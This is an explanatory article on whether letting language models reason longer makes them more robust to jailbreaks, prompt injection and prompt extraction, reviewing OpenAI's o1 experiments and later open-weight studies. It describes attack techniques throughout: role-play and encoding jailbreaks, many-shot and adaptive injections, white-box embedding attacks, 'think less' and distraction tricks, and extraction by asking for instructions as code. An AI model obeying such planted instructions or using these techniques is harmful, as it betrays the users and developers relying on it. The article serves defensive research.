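# Inference-time compute as the price of adversarial robustness in language models

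## How a language model is attacked, and where computation can be spent to defend it

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone designs inputs to make it fail. For a large language model, the system behind chatbots and coding assistants, failure may mean writing instructions that the developer has forbidden or forwarding a user's private mail to a stranger. Developers have long tried to prevent such failures through training before they release a model. In 2025 and 2026, several of them also tried to make models more robust by using more computation on each request. This is called inference-time compute, as opposed to the computation used in training.

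A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another round of computation. The simplest way to use more computation on a request is therefore to let the model write more before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps, called thinking, before it gives its answer. Most reasoning models have a setting or a token limit, called the reasoning effort, that controls how long the thinking runs. Higher effort makes the answer slower and more expensive, and on hard problems usually better.

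### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack by the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as a prompt meant to get around restrictions on what a model may output. For example, a museum might run a chatbot with orders never to give away the answer to a children's treasure hunt. The chatbot refuses a child who asks for the answer directly, but may well reveal it if the child asks for a bedtime story in which a night guard mutters the answer to himself. Role-play is one of several families of technique that NIST lists. Others put the request in Morse code, Base64 or a less common language, which the model can still read but which looks very different from anything in its safety training. A jailbreak that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain is called a universal jailbreak.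 This kind worries developers most, because an attacker who has found one doesn't have to devise a new one for every question.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) tests a harmless version. The model receives a factual question and a web page that contains the answer. The researchers add instructions to the page to output "COMPROMISED" instead, and the attack succeeds if that word appears. In another test, the user wants the sum of two numbers and the planted text is meant to make the model answer 42.

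The stakes rise when the model is an agent, that is, when it can browse, send mail or run code, since the planted line can then ask for an action. The weakness has a structural cause, which NIST describes: instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, as one stretch of text. The person harmed is often the user, who has done nothing wrong. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to separate it from cases in which the user types the overriding instructions; the plain term usually means the indirect kind.)

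Both definitions assume a specification, the rules for what a model should do, refuse or ignore. For the web page, the rule is simple and anyone can see whether the model broke it. Jailbreaks are often harder to judge. Zaremba and colleagues report that even human evaluators struggle to agree on whether a model has violated its policy when someone asks for help with plagiarism and the model replies with general remarks on how plagiarists work.

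### Attack success rate, and why attempts matter

Researchers measure robustness by the attack success rate. In its simplest form this is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Many benchmarks count differently, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out: they allow several attempts at each forbidden request and score the request as a success if any attempt works. The two figures can lie far apart. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

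$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred. A defence that cuts the rate per attempt to 0.2% lowers the chance over a hundred attempts to about 18%. An attacker who can retry freely then needs about ten times as many attempts, but can still succeed.

In practice, some requests are much easier to get through than others, and the average hides this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that with repeated attempts, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially for any single problem, but its average over problems of unequal difficulty can shrink much more slowly, along a power law. In the invented example below, both columns start from the same 2% average.

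| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds at 2% per attempt | One request in ten succeeds at 20%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The success rate for one attempt does not determine the rate for a hundred, which has to be measured. Nguyen and colleagues measured it on Llama 2-7B, a small open model that is now old. They gave it 50 harmful requests from a standard test list in their original wording, without a jailbreak. The model complied with none of them on a single attempt, but over a hundred attempts per request at ordinary sampling settings, it produced at least one apparent success on every request by one judging method and on half of them by another.

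The gap between 100% and 50% comes from how the responses were judged. One method counted any response without a stock phrase of refusal as a success; the other had a second language model rate whether the response was specific and convincing. Some of the hundred responses were incoherent or off the subject, which a keyword check cannot detect. The two methods differed even more on attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, with a success rate of 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the rating model. On one target, 31 of 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues did not check either method against human labels, so neither figure can be taken as the true rate. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the method of judging.

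### What the attacker knows, and whether the attack changes

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A black-box attacker can send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, which makes the search for a working attack far more systematic. NIST puts a range of grey-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the parameters. Outsiders rarely have white-box access to a company's closed model, but anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Attacks found on open-weight models sometimes work on closed models too. Testers use white-box attacks mainly to learn how bad the worst case is.

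An adaptive attack changes in response to how its target behaves, while a fixed attack stays the same against every target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses both kinds. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses one default pop-up and landing page for each case. Its adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and rework the page after each. Because the adaptive attacker learns from failure, its tenth attempt is likely to be better than its first, in which case the formula for independent attempts understates the risk.

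A low attack success rate against a fixed list of old jailbreaks is weak evidence of robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Earlier evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Three places to spend computation

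A provider can spend computation on defending a model before release, through adversarial training. While the model is handling a request, the provider can let it think for longer. The provider can also run separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form for image classifiers. In the notation of Zaremba and colleagues, the objective is

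$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in T} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input from the data $D$, $y$ is the right response, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is. The inner step searches a set $T$ of permitted alterations for the one that makes the model most wrong. The outer step adjusts the model to do better on that worst case, and training repeats both steps many times. Training is slower because every update needs fresh attacks, but answering a request afterwards takes no more computation than before.

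The first problem is that someone has to define $T$, the set of things attackers may do, in advance. For images, Mądry and colleagues could say that no pixel may change by more than a small amount, which is crude but definite. Nobody has a comparable rule for language, where a bedtime story and a line of Morse code can carry the same request. Adversarial training has made language models harder to jailbreak, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, but the space of possible inputs is so large and varied that it is hard to find the right attacks to train on. Zaremba and colleagues compare this kind of training to a game of whack-a-mole. In *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of agents under prompt injection, larger training sets and more successful training attacks did not guarantee a more robust model, probably because the attacks covered too few distinct strategies.

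Adversarial training also often lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under their strongest attack, the adversarially trained network classified only 45.8% correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that in some settings the loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable. Its example is a task with one reliable clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and a great many weak clues. Averaging the weak clues gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can change every clue slightly can make the weak clues point to the wrong label. Any classifier that reaches 99% on ordinary data therefore scores at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only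 the reliable clue scores 95% with or without the attack. More training data does not help, because the trade-off is built into the task.

That proof concerns a toy problem, so the loss of accuracy in language models has to be measured. *PIPETTE* reports recent results on 97 agent tasks with no attack present. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed 61.86% of them before adversarial training and between 49.48% and 60.82% after it, depending on the training method and the data. In the best case, it completed one fewer task than before. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did worse, falling from 40.21% to between 15.46% and 29.90%.

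Longer thinking does not require a list of attacks. The provider raises the reasoning effort, the same setting that improves answers to ordinary questions, which led Zaremba and colleagues to propose it as an alternative to adversarial training. Robustness gained this way would come with better ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce it. The extra compute is used on requests instead of in training, and the provider must apply it to every request, including harmless ones, unless it can tell which ones need it. Longer thinking can help a model apply its specification to an unusual case, but even in principle it cannot supply rules that nobody has written or that the model never learned.

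The last place to spend computation is outside the model's own answer, on a safeguard classifier. This classifier flags forbidden inputs or outputs, and is either a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's internal state. Checking the input can stop a request before the main model writes anything, and checking the output can catch forbidden text that a clever input got the model to produce. NIST considers such detectors a useful extra layer, but cautions that attackers can target them too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, in which case it adds less protection than it seems to.

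Checks of this kind add serving overhead and can block ordinary requests. Serving overhead is the extra computation that a safeguard adds to answering requests. A percentage overhead is meaningful only relative to a particular model, because a classifier that adds 25% to the computation of one model adds 2.5% to that of a model that uses ten times as much. The refusal rate is the share of ordinary traffic that the model or safeguard blocks. A provider can always lower the attack success rate by blocking more requests, down to zero if it blocks everything, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate need to be read together.

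Before 2025 there was little reason to expect that more computation alone would help defend models. Developers had scaled up pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by orders of magnitude. This improved most capabilities but did not reliably improve robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that without specific safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. In a 2024 talk quoted by Zaremba and colleagues, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said of his own field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

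Inference-time computation may be different. If it is, how much does the robustness it provides cost per request? Is that robustness a safety property in its own right, or a byproduct of greater capability that providers can present as a safety gain?

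## OpenAI's 2025 experiments: letting o1 models think longer under attack

Zaremba and colleagues tested their proposal on OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and published the results in January 2025. One test also included the full o1 model, and another used o1-v, a variant that accepts images. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the figures below do not describe its current ones.

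Most of the experiments vary how much effort the attacker makes, such as the length of the planted text, the number of attempts or the number of optimisation steps, and how much the model thinks before it answers. For each combination, the researchers drew several answers to each of many prompts and counted how often the attacker got the intended result. The charts plot thinking on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor.

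The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks, gave the models no information about the attacks and, except in the image tests, added no defensive prompt. They lengthened the models' thinking the same way OpenAI does for hard mathematics. Any gain in robustness as the models think longer should therefore come from the extra thinking. But the models had already been through OpenAI's ordinary safety training, so the experiments cannot show how much the extra thinking would have helped without it.

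### A multiplication with a span to ignore

The simplest task is arithmetic. The prompt opens by telling the model to ignore everything between two tags. The tagged text follows, and the attacker can put anything in it except a closing tag. A question comes after it, such as 66 × 53, for which the right answer is 3,498. The attacker tries to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one (3,499), or the right answer times seven (24,486).

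Nothing about this is dangerous, and that is why it is useful. The rule is in the prompt, every question has one right answer, and a simple comparison of numbers shows whether the attack worked. Zaremba and colleagues call such tasks unambiguous. (Their text and worked examples use two-digit numbers, while several chart captions mention four-digit ones. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which is right, but the same pattern appears on MATH, a collection of much harder problems.)

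The researchers attacked this task in three ways. One was a many-shot attack, which fills the span with a long series of examples in which similar questions receive the answer the attacker wants. Language models tend to continue a pattern, and a longer series strengthens this tendency. The many-shot attack doesn't change in response to the target's answers. Another was an adaptive attack, in which a small reasoning model writes an attack, gets a description of how the target responded, and tries again, up to 25 times.

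The third attack needs white-box access. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The attacker calculates which vectors make the wrong answer most likely and inserts them directly into the span instead of text.

One published transcript shows how thinking can help. The span held 22 examples that all led to the answer 42. The model noted this pattern in its thinking and considered whether the user wanted 42. It then went back to the opening instruction, concluded that only the last question counted, worked out the product in parts and answered 3,498. A model that has to answer at once cannot make this kind of check.

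### Success falls towards zero, sometimes after a rise

The many-shot results follow the same pattern for every arithmetic task and every attacker goal. The attack succeeds more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tends to zero as the model thinks longer.

In some cases the success rate first goes up. With very little thinking, the attack that asks for seven times the right answer fails; with somewhat more it often works; with a lot more it fails again. The reason is that a model can only give seven times the right answer if it can work out the right answer. In the summary that accompanied the paper, Zaremba and colleagues make the same point about adding one. The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

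$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model can produce the target}) \times P(\text{it follows the attacker, if it can}).$$

More thinking raises the chance that the model can do what the attacker asks and lowers the chance that it goes along with the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 0.1 and 0.9 for very short thinking, 0.8 and 0.6 for medium thinking, and 1.0 and 0.02 for long thinking. Multiplying each pair gives attack success rates of 9%, 48% and 2%. A low success rate at the lowest effort can therefore mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's request, not that it resists the attack, and a small increase in effort can make the attack succeed more often.

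Results on arithmetic were similar with the adaptive attacker, but those charts are harder to interpret. Their horizontal axis measures the model's computation over one run of the attacker, which ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. It is unclear from the captions whether this is a total or an average. If it is a total, runs in which the attacker keeps failing use more computation simply because they last longer, and some of the apparent benefit of thinking would be an artefact. The many-shot charts do not have this problem, so they are better evidence.

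Longer thinking helped against the white-box attack in nearly all the arithmetic tasks, but the attack could still succeed. When the researchers let the attack's vectors grow freely, some reached more than 1,000 times the size of ordinary ones, and adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to 100%. Longer thinking helped more when the researchers capped the vectors at the average size of an ordinary one, but attacks with enough capped vectors still worked well even at the longest thinking tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a later paper, also describes the benefit as fading when attackers have white-box access or can use images.

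In one transcript from the uncapped attack, the model had to find the smallest whole number $b$ for which a quadratic expression factorises. It listed the divisors of 2,008, found the right answer, 259, noted that it should ignore the tagged text, repeated that the answer was 259, and then wrote 42. The attackers had optimised the vector to produce normal thinking followed by the wrong answer, and it did so here on a new problem. Correct thinking therefore does not guarantee that the model will give the answer it reached, at least when an attacker has access to the model's internals.

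The web-page test, which plants an instruction to output "COMPROMISED", is closer to what agents face. Longer thinking brought the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. When the model received a sequence of web results with the instruction planted in the last one, the attack almost never worked once the model thought for long enough. Raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference in this version, possibly because other messages came between the last page and the final answer. The planted instructions did not adapt to the model, so a success rate of zero is encouraging but not strong evidence that longer thinking would stop a determined attacker.

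Images gave the weakest result. Zaremba and colleagues asked o1-v to name the object in each picture, with the list of possible labels in the prompt. One set contained photographs that are naturally hard to classify. Another contained photographs whose pixels other researchers had slightly altered to fool Bard, a Google chatbot. On the altered photographs, accuracy rose by only a few percentage points as the model thought longer, and stayed between 54% and 60%. Even with the longest thinking, it was about thirty points lower than on the unaltered versions. Accuracy on the unaltered versions also rose, staying between 88% and 93%, so longer thinking may simply have made o1-v better at recognising objects in general.

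### Forty human attackers

The tests so far used programs or prepared attacks. Zaremba and colleagues also hired 40 people to attack o1-preview by hand. They tried to make the model break OpenAI's content rules on erotica, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, and expert human judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers ran the model at five levels of thinking, in random order, without telling the attackers which level they faced. They also rotated people between batches so that one person's style would not skew the results for a whole level.

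In the first phase, the attackers worked on each level until they had 20 successful prompts, 100 in all, and the researchers recorded how many attempts each success took. In the second phase, they tried each prompt on the other four levels, so each level was tested with 80 transferred prompts. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval, calculated from the percentages with Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples.

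| Level of thinking | Mean attempts per success | Transferred prompts that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 36% | 27–47% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% | 21–41% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 21% | 14–31% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% | 13–30% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 19% | 12–29% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about 9% at the lowest level and 4.4% at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differ. The factor of two is a rough estimate because there were only 20 successes at each level. On the same assumption, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.7.

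The results for the transferred prompts support an equally limited conclusion. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so it is probably real. The difference between levels 2 and 5 is about 11 points, with a margin of about 13, so it could be chance. The top three levels had 17, 16 and 15 successes out of 80, which are too close to rank, and Zaremba and colleagues describe them as similar.

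These margins are probably too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula makes margins of error too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so the correction for a sample of 80 is small. Clustering, which the paper also examines, is a bigger worry, because test items are often related. Forty people wrote the prompts here, and two prompts by the same person may well use the same trick, in which case 80 prompts carry less information than 80 independent ones would. On the other hand, any two levels had 60 of their 80 prompts in common, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise than comparing totals, but the OpenAI paper gives only the totals.

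The distribution of prompts was also biased. The researchers tested the lowest level on prompts that had beaten levels 2 to 5, and the highest on prompts that had beaten levels 1 to 4. If more thinking makes a model harder to break, the prompts found at high levels are stronger, and the lowest level received more of them. This would exaggerate a difference between the levels, but could not produce one if thinking had no effect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on a public competition in breaking AI agents, found the same pattern between models, with attacks that worked on the more robust ones transferring better to the others. The researchers also did not rerun each prompt at the level where it had first succeeded. Since a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, an unknown number of prompts would have failed there too.

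The experiment shows that o1-preview was easier to break when it thought very little, but there was no sign of the attack success rate falling to zero. At the highest level, people still broke the model after about 23 attempts on average, and nearly one in five transferred prompts worked. The experiment also doesn't show how much computation the improvement took, because the paper numbers the levels from 1 to 5 without stating how much each one used.

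Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer thinking generally helped open-weight models resist prompt injection too. Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the competition in March and April 2025, and almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Switching on reasoning made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning brought o3-mini, a successor to o1-mini, a negligible benefit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls this evidence inconclusive. These were side observations in a contest with other aims, but unlike the web-page test, the contest involved people who changed their attacks when the attacks failed.

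*Climbing the Hill* (2026) also found that more thinking reduced attack success, though the improvement was far smaller than for o1 on arithmetic. Raising GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning effort from low to high cut the overall success rate of prompt injections from 19.4% to 17.6% for a single attempt, and from 48.4% to 43.6% within ten attempts.

### Misuse requests, where the rule itself is unclear

Most people who worry about jailbreaks are concerned with requests for harmful information, and for these requests the results depend on the attack. Zaremba and colleagues took their requests from StrongREJECT, a public test of whether models give away forbidden information. In one experiment they combined 60 requests that broke OpenAI's rules with 35 known jailbreaks from social media and research papers. For each request they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses, which came from the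 three or four most damaging jailbreaks. This is stricter than averaging over all 35, where many useless jailbreaks could obscure a few that work. Robustness rose almost steadily as o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 thought longer.

The adaptive attacker did much better with such requests. It could rewrite them in any way that might still draw out relevant information, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model thought. The researchers found little evidence that thinking helped.

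Their explanation is that the grader and the model applied different rules. Early on, the attacker usually tried removing any sign of bad intent from the request. Suppose the original request is for help getting into a neighbour's house, and the attacker instead asks how a pin-tumbler lock works. A model that explains the lock breaks no rule. But the grader compared responses with the original request, so it would find this one relevant and count a success for the attacker. On this account, the model followed its specification, and more thinking could only have led it to the same answer.

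A similar problem affected the many-shot attack. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests. When the researchers put the requests into the past tense, asking how people used to do something, the success rate reached 25% in places and did not clearly fall with more thinking. The researchers read some of the responses and decided that the task was ambiguous. One response was the general answer about plagiarism mentioned in the previous section, which the grader marked as help with wrongdoing, though the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

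The explanation is plausible, and the way the grader worked makes such errors likely. But the paper does not report how many of the attacker's successes broke no rule, so some may have been real failures. The reasoning may also be circular, because the researchers concluded that the past-tense task was ambiguous after seeing that thinking did not help. If every failure can be attributed to ambiguity afterwards, the claim that thinking works on unambiguous tasks cannot be disproved.

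We can tell the two kinds of task apart without looking at the results by checking whether human judges agree. They agreed perfectly with the automatic grader on the web-page task, but often disagreed with one another on the misuse requests. In the experiment with 40 human attackers, where people did the judging and the targets were OpenAI's actual content rules, thinking longer helped somewhat. That fits the view that the automatic grader hid part of the benefit, but it isn't proof, because the attackers were different too.

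Whoever is right about the grader, the attacker in these tests often got useful information. Much information has both harmless and harmful uses, so a specification may permit an answer that serves a harmful purpose. The developer then has to change the specification or accept the risk, because having the model think longer about each request doesn't change what the specification permits.

### Attacks on the amount of thinking

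If thinking protects a model, an attacker can try to make it think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to do this through human testing and call it the "think less" attack. They added it to a many-shot attack of 64 examples, which was enough to defeat the models when they thought only briefly. The combination was consistently more successful than an ordinary many-shot attack. It worked well on o1-mini, whose thinking became much shorter, and less well on o1-preview, though the researchers acknowledge that a different prompt might have worked on that model too.

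A provider can at least detect this by measuring how long the model thought and flagging unusually short times. Easy questions also lead to short thinking, so the provider would need to know roughly how long the model should take on a given question.

Because this attack worked by cutting the model's thinking short, the researchers checked whether the other attacks had done the same. If they had, a provider that asked for more thinking might not have received it under attack. In most cases the amount of thinking had not changed much, and with the capped white-box attack it sometimes increased.

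The opposite problem, thinking too long, is harder to interpret. At every level of effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than in cases with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unproductive loops and call it "nerd sniping", a joking term for distracting a clever person with an absorbing puzzle. In some runs, their adaptive attacker found a version of this trick by itself, giving the model something else to spend its effort on.

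This finding and the main result can both hold because they rest on different comparisons. The main result is that attacks succeed less often on average when a provider raises the effort setting. This finding compares requests at the same setting, where the length of the thinking depends on the request. A confusing attack may both prolong the thinking and be more likely to work, in which case the longer thinking is not why the attack succeeds, and cutting it short would not help.

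Later studies give reasons to be careful about treating length as a cause. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents under prompt injection, measuring the length of the whole run and not just the thinking. Models that had longer runs when not under attack tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50, but within any one model the correlation was about zero, so length itself was probably not what made some models more vulnerable. *D-REX* (2025) also found that models with longer reasoning were easier to jailbreak. After looking at short and long reasoning within each model, it treats length as unlikely to be the main cause but leaves the question open.

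To settle this question for o1, researchers would have to give the model the same request and attack while forcing it to think for different lengths of time. The paper has no such test for the longest 5% of cases. Deliberate distraction is still a real risk, because *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit very long reasoning and that higher reasoning effort alone did not reliably protect GPT-5-mini.

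The practical difficulty for a provider is that the effort setting only partly controls what the model does. Zaremba and colleagues say they did not try to teach the models to use their thinking time well, and they consider teaching them to do so a promising direction for further work.

### Four conditions for robustness, and the one that thinking serves

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model has to meet if it is to respond more safely under attack:

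1. The model can divide what it reads into its parts, above all into instructions and data, and can tell which instructions take priority.
2. A specification exists that settles what the model should allow or refuse and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either because the text is in front of it or because it learned the rules in training.
4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike anything in its training.

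OpenAI's researchers claim only that more thinking helps a model apply its rules to strange cases, and that even there it isn't a complete solution. The model has to work out what the case involves, recall the rule and check one against the other, and with more tokens it can do this in steps. This ability matters more under attack than in ordinary use, because attackers deliberately produce strange cases. But more thinking cannot supply a rule that is missing or that the model never learned.

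The researchers compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. A judge with more time makes fewer careless mistakes, but extra time doesn't fix a badly written law. They attribute the problem in the misuse experiments to loopholes in the specification rather than to how the model applied it.

The four conditions also explain why the arithmetic results are so clean. In that task, tags separate the attacker's text from the question, and the prompt states the rule plainly. The first three conditions therefore hold before the model starts to think, and it only has to apply the rule. This isolates the effect of thinking, but the results are a poor guide to how much thinking would help a deployed agent. An agent that reads a customer's mail gets no tags around the dishonest sentences, and its rules for handling them may be vague or incomplete.

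Dividing up the input and applying the rules are harder to separate than the list suggests. In the transcript with 22 examples, the model used much of its thinking to work out which text lay inside the tags and which question it had to answer. In another transcript, from the capped white-box attack, the planted vector was unreadable. The model reread the prompt several times, guessed at different words for the damaged part, recognised that it lay inside the tags, and multiplied 86 by 72 correctly. Both times, thinking seems to have helped the model sort the input into its parts, which is the first condition on the list. If that holds more widely, the researchers have slightly understated their case on prompt injection, where telling data from instructions is most of the problem.

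The researchers make no such argument for rules that are missing or unclear. They also leave open whether the attack success rate would approach zero in every setting, since they tested a limited set of tasks and a limited range of thinking time. They anticipate the objection that they are presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, and reply that in earlier work, scores on similar tests fell as capability rose.

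## Open-weight models, and what changes when the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI's researchers said little about how they lengthened the o1 models' thinking, and outsiders could not read the models' reasoning. With open-weight models, anyone can control the length of the reasoning and read all of it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, a July 2025 paper from Princeton University, NVIDIA and other institutions, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models belong to the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, and two are versions of R1 with extra safety training. The researchers varied the thinking budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens and scored the robustness of the final answer and the reasoning separately. More thinking improved the final answer's score or left it unchanged, but lowered the reasoning's score.

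### Budget forcing

The researchers set the length of the reasoning by budget forcing, a technique that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025). A reasoning model normally ends its thinking by writing a special marker and then gives its answer. If the thinking reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. If the model writes the marker before reaching the budget, the software replaces it with "Wait", and the model continues thinking.

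In one example from Muennighoff and colleagues, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait" it rereads the question, spells the word out again and finds three.

Cutting thinking short has a more predictable effect than prolonging it. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested both on competition mathematics. Most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from the low end of the scale, where models had to answer before they had finished. Adding "Wait" to prolong thinking gave inconsistent results. Some models alternated between a right and a wrong answer, and most answers stayed the same. Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about six forced continuations, and that too many could send the model into a loop.

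In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that three open models, two of them among the 12, thought for about 350 tokens on average about short questions on personal data when allowed to stop on their own. If the security tests need similar amounts, a budget of 100 tokens cuts off most of the thinking, and a budget of 16,000 forces the model to continue long after it would have stopped. Comparing security results at these two extremes therefore mixes the harm of interrupting a model with the benefit of prolonging its thinking. A provider that already lets its model finish can gain only from prolonging the thinking.

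### Results when only the answer counts

The prompt injection test used 500 prompts, each containing a task, some data and an unrelated question planted in the data. In one, the task is to explain a statute, and the data ends by asking what books mainly consist of. The prompt tells the model to follow only the task and never to treat the data as instructions. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, ignored the planted question about 35% of the time at the shortest reasoning budget and about 75% at the longest, 16,000 tokens. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is only a few points, so the improvement is real. But even at the longest budget, the planted question still worked about a quarter of the time, although the attack did not adapt to the model.

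The second test was prompt extraction, in which a user tries to get the model to reveal confidential text from its instructions. Zaremba and colleagues had not tried this. The 570 cases came from a collection of attacks. In one example, the model guards a bank's password and the user asks it to convert its instructions into Python code. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and about 80% with the largest.

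Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of 450 plainly harmful requests at every thinking budget tested. The researchers suggest that more thinking didn't help because such requests are ambiguous, as Zaremba and colleagues argued for o1. Another possible explanation is that the researchers wrote an explicit rule into the prompts for the injection and extraction tests, but added none to the harmful requests. The model could use extra thinking to check the prompt against a written rule in the first two tests, but had only what it had learned in training to rely on in the third.

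Later work shows that thinking does not protect every model against injection. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with thinking switched on and off from identical starting points. Thinking lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it from 6% to 51% against a small Nemotron model and from 62% to 80% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Nemotron model may have been too weak to carry out the planted task without thinking, the same effect that made some attacks on o1 succeed more often at first. That explanation is less likely for Gemini, which already followed most of the injections without thinking.

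### Results when the reasoning counts

The researchers then ignored the final answer and checked whether the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted. On the injection test, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On the extraction test, it fell by roughly 60%. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by between 20% and 40%. The researchers call this an inverse scaling law, meaning that more thinking makes the model less robust if attackers can see the reasoning.

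They support it with a simple argument about probability. Call a token bad if it gives the attacker something, such as part of a secret. Suppose that at every step, if no bad token has appeared yet, the next one is bad with a probability of at least $p$. Each token is then harmless with a probability of at most $1-p$, and $L$ tokens in a row are all harmless with a probability of at most $(1-p)^L$. It follows that

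$$P(\text{at least one bad token in } L) \ge 1-(1-p)^L.$$

This is the formula for repeated attacks from the first section, with tokens in place of attempts. If $p$ is 0.0001, the chance of a bad token is at least 1% after 100 tokens and at least 80% after 16,000.

One of the argument's two claims needs no assumption about $p$. A longer text includes the shorter text it grew from, so it is at least as likely to contain a bad token. Budget forcing extends the reasoning in this way, because a model with a budget of 16,000 tokens writes its first 100 under the same conditions as a model with a budget of 100. For a test that looks for a particular word or password, the curve was therefore certain to fall, and the experiment measured how far.

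The other claim, that the risk never drops below some fixed $p$, is doubtful. As a rough check, the table compares the figures for R1-Qwen-14B with two constant risks.

| Tokens of reasoning | Chance of a bad token if the risk stays at 0.0001 | Chance of a bad token if the risk stays at 0.001 | Reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B that failed the injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | about 10% |
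| 16,000 | 80% | almost 100% | more than 80% |

A risk of 0.001 per token fits the first 100 tokens. If that risk had stayed constant, almost no reasoning would have passed at 16,000 tokens. Assuming the true pass rate at that length is not far below 20%, the average risk per token after the first 100 was only about a tenth of the initial risk. Either the danger is concentrated early in the reasoning, or some prompts are much riskier than others and fail first. The inequality still holds if $p$, the minimum risk per token, is small enough. But if $p$ is one in a billion, the inequality guarantees only a 0.0016% chance of failure after 16,000 tokens, which is too low to be useful to a provider.

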